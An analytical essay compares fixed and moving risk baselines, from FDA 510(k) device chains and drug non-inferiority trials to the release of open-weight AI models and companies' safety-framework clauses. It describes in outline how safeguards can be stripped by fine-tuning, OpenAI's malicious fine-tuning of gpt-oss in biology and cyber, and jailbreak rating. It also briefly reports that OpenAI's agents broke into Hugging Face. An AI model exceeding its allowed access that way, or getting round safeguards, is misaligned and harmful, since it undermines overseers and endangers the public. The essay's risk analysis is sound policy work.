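In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued the manufacturer of her pacemaker lead after it failed. The Supreme Court ruled that FDA clearance did not block her lawsuit, partly because the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". It noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. Defenders of the 510(k) route can reply that the FDA cleared this lead in 1982, before Congress added the current definition of equivalence in 1990.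 That definition requires a device with new technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate.

The new definition did not satisfy the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked to review the route. In 2011 its committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a reliable test of safety and effectiveness while its standard was equivalence to an earlier device. The committee was right that equivalence to an untested device proves little about safety. It advised the FDA to design a replacement but stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. The FDA replied the same day that it was open to improvements but did not think the route should be eliminated.

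### The ancestry of a metal hip

A hip replacement has a ball, which sits on a stem in the thigh bone, and a cup, which the surgeon fixes in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip both surfaces are metal, and as they wear they can release cobalt and chromium into the body. The manufacturer DePuy sold one such family of implants under the name ASR. The last steps of its regulatory ancestry appear in DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) and in two records that the software company Innolitics has copied from FDA files, *DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Cup System* and *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*:

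| Date | Device | Devices it was equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1976 | McKee–Farrar, Ring and Sivash metal hips | None needed |
| August 2005 | ASR, with balls of 39 to 55 mm | Two metal-on-metal systems, and a ball with adapter sleeves from 1997 |
| January 2008 | ASR 300 cup | The 2005 ASR and two other cups, one with a file number from 1982 |
| July 2008 | ASR XL, with balls of 57 to 63 mm | The 2005 ASR, the ASR 300 and five other products |

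The complete tree is much larger. *The 510k ancestry of metal on metal hip* (2013), by Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves, over more than five decades. The ASR XL's metal-on-metal surfaces traced back to the three hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients with them needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hips.

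Ardaugh and colleagues also found that no single ancestor of the ASR XL had its combination of a porous surface, metal-on-metal contact and very large balls. DePuy had used split predicates, matching each feature to a different device. Some of the large balls among these ancestors came from partial hip replacements, where the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup. The original Metasul, the only metal-on-metal hip then in use with good clinical evidence, had balls of at most 32 mm and a layer of plastic inside its cup.

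DePuy's application for the ASR XL described the change as simply adding sizes and contained no clinical data. The FDA cleared the device 86 days after receiving the application.

Two months later, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery unusually often. *Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (2011) reports the registry's later finding that surgeons had replaced or revised 9.3% of ASR XL hips within five years, against 3.4% of other conventional hips. Over the registry's 4,406 ASR XL operations, that difference would mean about 260 extra repeat operations in five years. Results in England and Wales were worse. When DePuy recalled the ASR hips worldwide, the medical news site Healio (2010) reported a five-year rate of about 13%. A year later, the British registry found that 29% of patients who had received the ASR total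 hip six years earlier had had it replaced, according to Cohen's BMJ article *Revision rates for metal on metal hip joints are double that of other materials* (2011).

These figures cover all sizes of the ASR XL system. Healio reported that the risk was highest with balls under 50 mm, which the FDA had cleared in 2005. So in July 2008 the agency could have correctly found the new sizes equivalent to the old ones and still cleared a bad product, because the baseline was failing.

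At the Australian rates, a trial that followed about 265 patients with each type of hip for five years would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same trial would have delayed a good implant by five years. Laboratory tests were quicker but misleading. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that the hips that failed had worn more than the tests submitted for clearance predicted. Since May 2016, forty years after the temporary arrangement began, the FDA has required premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hips, and it lists none as approved.

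A failed device could also remain a predicate. In RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the head of the FDA's device centre explains that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market, so a manufacturer's voluntary recall did not disqualify it. In 2023 the FDA published draft advice that manufacturers choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This advice is similar to the French railway rule, but it is only a recommendation.

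### The arithmetic of drift

Even if the first device in a chain is sound, later ones can get worse with each step. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for technology that changes through repeated clearances, each with a slightly different predicate. These chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one had 165.

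Suppose that each device may be 5% riskier than its predicate. After *n* steps, risk can reach 1.05^*n* times the original:

| Steps | Risk compared with the first device |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.63 |
| 15 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 2.65 |

The law contains no 5% allowance, but a difference that small is nearly impossible to detect in practice. If surgeons have to redo 3.4% of hip replacements within five years, a device that is 5% worse has a rate of 3.57%. A trial would need about 180,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each new device were 5% worse than the last, the rate would be 5.5% after ten steps and 9.0% after twenty, almost as high as the ASR XL's rate in Australia, even though every comparison could have shown no detectable difference.

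The same calculation applies when AI companies exempt models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and it explains the "boiling frog" warning about successive AI releases.

The table shows the most that such a rule could allow, not what will happen. The rule would also allow each device to be 5% safer than the last, which would cut risk by 40% over ten steps. Risk drifts in one direction only if something pushes it that way, such as a cheaper material or an implant that is quicker to fit. Most conventional hip implants in the US also came through 510(k), and implants of this kind mostly do well. The ASR's ancestry began with poor devices, and its designers then combined features that nobody had tested together, so it wasn't a case of slow drift either.

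A fixed comparator would stop the drift, but it would become outdated. If typical hip implants became twice as safe over twenty years, a new implant could be twice as dangerous as its competitors and still match the original. A manufacturer would do better to compare a new device with both the original and the best device now in use.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment passes, becomes the standard, and serves as the comparator in the next trial.

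The margins can be wide. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the standard drug's effect, or more if patients would notice a smaller loss. Suppose the first drug cures 40 more patients in every 100 than a placebo. If each new drug keeps only half of its predecessor's effect, the second cures 20 more than a placebo, the third 10 and the fourth 5.

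That worst case is unlikely because the burden of proof is on the new drug's maker. A drug that is exactly as bad as the margin allows normally has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, so three in a row would all pass about once in 64,000 attempts. Sloppy trials raise that chance. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, it can rise to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups' results become more alike. At those rates, three bad drugs in a row would pass about once in 1,000 to 2,000 attempts. A 510(k) submission usually includes no comparable test in patients, so it offers less protection against drift than a drug trial does.

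Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin partly to the original drug's placebo trials, so that each later drug has to keep some of an effect that researchers once measured directly.
- The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible, according to *Through the looking glass*. This shows whether either drug works at all, but doctors cannot ethically give a placebo in place of a treatment that saves lives.
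- *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain by testing every option in one trial. It was designed to find how short a course of treatment can be, where researchers might otherwise shorten the course a little in each successive trial.

Devices rarely have a placebo, but regulators can still hold them to a fixed standard. Since 2019 the FDA has let makers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of testing directly against an earlier device (a predicate). Those criteria change only when the FDA revises them, no matter how many devices pass.

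### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all medical AI in the US has come through the 510(k) route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because it finds devices mainly by searching for AI terms in their public summaries.

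In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, three-quarters of them in radiology. Of the 159 cleared through 510(k), they could identify the main predicate (the earlier device used for comparison) for 155. The median predicate was 2.2 years old. If every gap in a chain of predicates were that long, the chain would go through ten generations in 22 years.

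About a third of the 141 different predicates did not use AI. Comparing an AI device with one of these can be reasonable if, for example, both products measure the same thing on a scan and the manufacturer tests the new one's accuracy. But a trained model can fail in ways that are hard to predict from the older product's safety record, such as missing tumours on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The FDA can require extra tests for a whole type of device, whichever predicate the company chooses, and for AI devices these tests probably matter more than the comparison.

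Outsiders would struggle to detect drift in these chains. Suppose a program misses 10 of every 100 brain bleeds, and each successor misses 5% more bleeds than the last. The tenth successor would miss about 16. To detect this, a researcher would need each product's sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), preferably measured on the same images. Almarie and colleagues found both figures in only 29% of the 2024 summaries, and data on patients' race or ethnicity in 15%. The FDA sees more than it publishes, so its reviewers may know more about drift than outsiders can learn from the summaries. Strong clinical evidence is also rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials in the summaries of only six of 691 devices listed up to 2023.

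AI products also change after clearance, and a significant change normally requires a new 510(k). A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission in advance. The company lists the updates it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without another review. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its program on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed set of test cases.

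A threshold like that is a fixed baseline, so a hundred updates could not push performance on those cases below 90%. If the plan only required each version to be about as good as the previous one, drift would return within a single product. The law also limits drift between products, since only the version the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate, not later versions released under the plan. In 2024, only 28 of the 168 devices had such a plan.

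Generative AI fits this system badly, because a chatbot that can discuss any symptom has no narrow intended use to match with a predicate's. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The agency published a discussion paper on such devices in August, with comments open until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The paper suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. This would judge a device mainly by how well it performs rather than by its similarity to an older product.

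Some software may face less scrutiny overall. According to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026), the FDA said in January 2026 that it would ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician.

The August paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring exposed the ASR hip's failures only because Australia and Britain kept registries that recorded which implant each patient received and whether it later failed. A company can withdraw faulty software much faster than a surgeon can replace a hip, but someone still has to record the missed diagnoses and trace them to the software.

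## Open-weight models and the risk already in the world

Unlike faulty diagnostic software, a language model's weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. Developers who publish weights have to judge the risk in advance, often by comparison with a baseline, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. The method got a formal structure in early 2024, and within months a US government agency used similar reasoning to advise against restricting open models.

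### Six steps for judging open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of marginal risk to the deliberate misuse of open models. The baseline is closed models or older technology such as web search. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, though a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

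Their framework has six steps. One of the threats they apply it to is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other software for security flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Skilled attackers already automate the search with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks.
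3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own software and patch what they find. They also build several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a criminal had successfully used an open model for this purpose. A closed model's provider can watch for misuse, but a request to find flaws in a program may well come from the person who maintains it.
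5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Language models can help defenders too, for example by making fuzzers test more of a program.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models do not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of people without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop and face-swapping software, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill could then use the result. Some of these models run on a phone. Victims had already come forward, and Kapoor and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop the models from spreading.

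The framework's greatest strength is that it requires people to state what they are comparing. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of its steps. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models have increased the risk. It doesn't show that they haven't, either, so in practice approval depends heavily on who has to produce the missing evidence.

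Steps 2 and 3 describe a world without open models, so the framework assesses open models as a group. Whether one developer's model adds anything to the open models already available is a much narrower question. Suppose a company releases an image generator that is exactly as good as existing ones at producing sexual images of real people. The company could truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, even though open image models together have made the problem considerably worse. Both comparisons are called marginal risk, and the difference between them matters for almost every release discussed below.

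Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, and it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The American decision to watch and wait

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden had ordered the study in his 2023 executive order on AI. The agency focused on the risks and benefits specific to open weights and left the dangers of AI in general to other policies. It supported making powerful models widely available and recommended that the government monitor them without mandating restrictions.

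The agency said that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It did not claim to have measured the marginal risk and found it small, and it therefore recommended collecting better evidence first. The Benton Institute's summary of the report, under the same title, lists some of the tasks the agency wanted officials to take on, including measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. If the evidence became worrying, the government could restrict access or take other measures.

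This was a reasonable position in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence of extra harm from open models in several areas. Its weakness is that if monitoring reveals that a model is dangerous, the government can restrict later models but has no means of restricting the one already released.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open models had mostly tested how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of what an attacker could do by retraining the model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could make it do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

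They imagined an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They then played that attacker with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which improve a model by rewarding successful answers. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less able. Then they trained it further in two fields:

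- For biology, they gave the model a web browser and a mixture of public and private biology datasets. They also used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to simulate what an attacker could access after getting around its safeguards. They also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

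| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
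| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both at 0% without hints | Not compared |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after retraining.

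Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most of the model's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising ideas, not from gaps in security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code on a private machine might manage that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

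According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company considered two questions before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not brought the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release, and they judge the marginal risk small.

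The finding of "at or near" is weaker than it sounds because it refers to the released gpt-oss without browsing. The fine-tuned version, which an attacker would want, was generally the strongest of the open models tested. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. If they had given DeepSeek the same training, the gap might have shrunk or disappeared. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, which is the safer mistake for a company deciding on a release.

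The comparison with open models also mattered fairly little to the release decision, because gpt-oss had already come out below the High level. The decision would have been harder if the model had reached High after another open model had already done so. A developer could then argue that refusing to release would protect nobody, and it would need some other reason to hold back. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could move the frontier to High or even critical levels without any single large step, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

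### Before AI or after it

A developer who compares a new open model with existing ones is using what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen) calls a post-AI baseline. This is a moving baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A pre-AI baseline is fixed and leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023.

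Suppose 100 amateurs attempt an attack. Two would succeed with the tools of 2023, six with today's open models, and seven with a new model. The new model's developer can truthfully report one extra success per 100 attempts on a post-AI baseline, or five on a pre-AI baseline. The first figure is the better guide to what would happen if this developer kept its model closed. The second shows how far AI as a whole has changed the danger, which a government would need to know to decide whether to pay for better defences.

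Both figures should be in attacks or deaths, because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which would be thousands of people, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, which would be less than one. The paper favors using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. A danger that AI itself creates, such as a system escaping human control, has no earlier level of risk to subtract.

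The usual objection to post-AI baselines is the "boiling frog" problem, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as absolute risk rising across the whole industry without anyone detecting it. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, also warns of this problem. Small increases in risk add up, as they do in a chain of medical devices where each is slightly worse than the last. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

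That last recommendation is the most demanding because an individual developer controls only its own models. If open models from five companies together make an attack too easy, a sixth company can avoid adding to the risk by withholding its own model, but it cannot reduce the existing total. Comparison with a pre-AI baseline would reveal the problem without establishing who has to fix it.

Company and industry documents contain both types of baseline. A footnote in Anthropic's safety policy refers to the best AI models of 2023, which is a fixed baseline but not strictly a pre-AI one, since GPT-4 was already on the market that year.

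The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework (2026) is a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The scale's baseline, or zero point, moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that rates above zero this year could rate zero next year even if it unlocks the same help.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, since a security team with limited time should put one that reveals something new ahead of one that reveals information any free model already provides. But the scores would be a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become. Even if every company's jailbreaks scored close to zero for five years, the help available to an attacker could have grown enormously.

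Whether a closed model belongs in the baseline also depends on how well jailbreaks work against it. A weaker open model adds little risk only if attackers can really get harmful help from the closed one. OpenAI assumed that they could when it removed o3's refusals for the biology comparison. This was a cautious estimate of what skilled attackers could already get from o3, but it could make a weaker open model look harmless when the closed model's safeguards mostly work. Anthropic, for instance, protects Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. If those classifiers stopped nine out of ten attackers, a somewhat weaker open model could still help far more attackers than Fable 5 does.

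### Weights that nobody can recall

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, object to using existing models as the baseline for open releases. They accept that comparison with other models can be useful. But a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, whereas open weights remain available. They argue that if each open release only has to match the last, risk could easily grow exponentially, and they call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

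Part of their objection is that a developer can't withdraw an open model after discovering a mistake. Suppose that a company's tests have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and that attackers who found it would do one unit of harm a month. If the company notices after two months and withdraws a closed model, the expected harm is 5% of two units, or 0.1. If the weights are open and remain useful to attackers for two years, it is 5% of 24 units, or 1.2. The expected harm from the open model is therefore twelve times as high, even with the same test result. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had re-deployed Claude Fable 5 and that the model was available worldwide, an option that developers of open models don't have.

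The rest of the objection is that a baseline made of open models can only rise, whereas companies can lower a baseline made of closed models by retiring a dangerous model or strengthening its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of an open model can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but people can keep sharing copies directly.

A defender of comparison can reply that, because nobody can recall the old models, refusing to release a new one of equal ability makes no one safer and deprives researchers and small companies of a model they could use. This reply is convincing when the two models are equal, but much weaker when the new one is slightly better, because even a small increase in what attackers can do is permanent. The reply also assumes that the tests would detect any difference, and Wallace and colleagues admit that some of their tests had margins of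 error several points wide.

The cost of misuse also falls after an open release. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker needed a budget of at least a million dollars, but only one group has to spend that money. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

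Developers would have less to fear from an open release if safeguards survived retraining, but the results so far are mixed. Tse and colleagues report that the most durable method is to remove hazardous material before training, though someone can still give the finished model the missing documents. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have done worse, and researchers have undone some of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. OpenAI filtered harmful material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model performed about as well in biology as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this result does not show that thorough filtering would fail.

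### What a laboratory trial can measure

All the gpt-oss results are test scores, and a high score does not mean that a model would help someone in a laboratory. Uplift studies try to measure how much a model helps people, usually compared with using the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models were not significantly better than the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the practical work.

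Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If two more people in the first group had finished, the models would have seemed to help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better, so the trial cannot rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 640 participants, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

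The separate tasks gave more information, because more people completed them. The group with models succeeded more often in four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, though even this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models most likely helped somewhat with individual steps, but the trial was too small to show whether this let more people finish.

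A company that wanted to release open weights could report this trial as "no significant uplift". A drug regulator would probably not accept that wording. The models would fail the non-inferiority test used for new drugs if the margin were 5 percentage points, because the interval extends to 7. The non-inferiority test is a better standard for an irreversible release because a small or careless trial counts against the developer. If a company only had to show no significant uplift, it could pass by recruiting too few people.

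Raman and colleagues want uplift studies to be a main source of evidence, but they warn against blocking a release over any measurable uplift. A very large trial could detect a trivial effect, so such a rule would penalize developers for testing well. They suggest that a small uplift should lead to further tests, and that developers should set the limit for release around a "substantial" increase, which leaves a margin before the risk becomes severe.

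Even a large and precise trial of mid-2025 models would not settle what later models can do. Models have improved greatly since then, and some of the weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues found in gpt-oss were general, such as poor planning and giving up too soon. Developers work hard to fix such weaknesses for ordinary customers, and a model that gets better at long office tasks may also get better at guiding a novice through weeks of laboratory work. People who have used AI every day for years may also get more out of it than the novices of 2025 did.

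Open weights add a further difficulty because people can keep improving a downloaded model for years, while a trial tests it only with the tools that exist at the time. They might fine-tune it, give it better software or combine it with other models. The developer would have to show that uplift is low today and likely to remain low under all these changes, and no trial can show that. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning is the best available substitute because it is designed to anticipate the changes, but it doesn't measure how real people would perform with the resulting model.

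### Open models in 2026

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to turn these arguments into a procedure. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI therefore helped write rules for its own products, although the rules are stricter than a simple comparison with existing models.

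Tse and colleagues say that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer cannot monitor users or limit access. Developers should judge the model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could make of it. They should also compare it with tools that people already have, and repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the model's design or the way they release it. The model then goes into one of three zones:

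- In the green zone, both the model and its likely modified versions pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong here after its weights are public, all that remains is for other people and organisations to strengthen their defences.

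According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each stage before the last was reversible, so the company could have stopped if the partners had found something alarming. This partly answers the Berkeley objection, because it reduces the chance of a mistake. But once the weights were public, GLM-5.3 became part of the baseline for everyone else.

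Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases means the threshold should change. They do not give a figure for the total or say who should enforce it.

They also base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One at the same level gets standardised tests, and one well below needs only lighter measures. This is another moving baseline. Suppose a company trains an open model that matches the best closed models in January but doesn't release it until December. By then the best closed models have improved, so the same weights could qualify for lighter measures.

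Whether that is sensible depends on how defenders used the eleven months. In cybersecurity, the delay can help a great deal because software companies can use the stronger closed models to find and patch flaws before attackers get an open model that can find them. If open models trail by six months and a company needs four months to find and fix its worst flaws, it has two months to spare. If the gap shrinks to three months, attackers get the open model a month before the company is ready. In 2024, NTIA wanted the US government to track this gap. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it for cyber abilities in a July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The estimate is directly relevant to the 2024 finding of low marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection, which assumed that defenders would keep access to better tools.

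The same delay helps much less in biology. Raman and colleagues observe that physical defences against biological and chemical attacks are often slower and more expensive to build than software patches. A closed model's one-year lead does not itself vaccinate anyone. An open model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be about as dangerous a year later, even if closed models had become much better. A developer therefore has much less reason to relax its tests for biological risk when an open model falls behind.

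## Company rules that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker

Unlike the developer of an open model, a company with a closed model can change its safeguards at any time and keeps paying to run them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival without such monitoring avoids that overhead.

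Some companies' written rules let them use weaker safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. None of the six openly gave cost as a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two to explain their reasoning in any detail, argued that strict safeguards at one company do little good when another has already released a model with the same dangerous abilities.

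### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them. The framework covers only severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

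The clause on rivals applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, on four conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
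- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this in principle, but only if OpenAI meets all four conditions.

The clause also mixes two baselines. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI defines the High level by how much a model helps beyond the tools of 2021, which is a fixed baseline. The clause then lets OpenAI choose safeguards by comparison with what rivals have released since. A model could therefore count as High because it helps far more than the tools of 2021, yet get weaker safeguards because a competitor released something similar last month. The public would still learn that the model is dangerous, but would lose some of the protection that a High rating normally triggers.

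OpenAI included the fourth condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition keeps OpenAI from having the worst safeguards, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from lowering them toward a rival's level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 30%, OpenAI could drop to 35%. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent these reductions, and it is the hardest of the four to check.

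OpenAI probably still has this clause. In May 2026 it published a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to class Astra as Critical. At the end of that month the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026.

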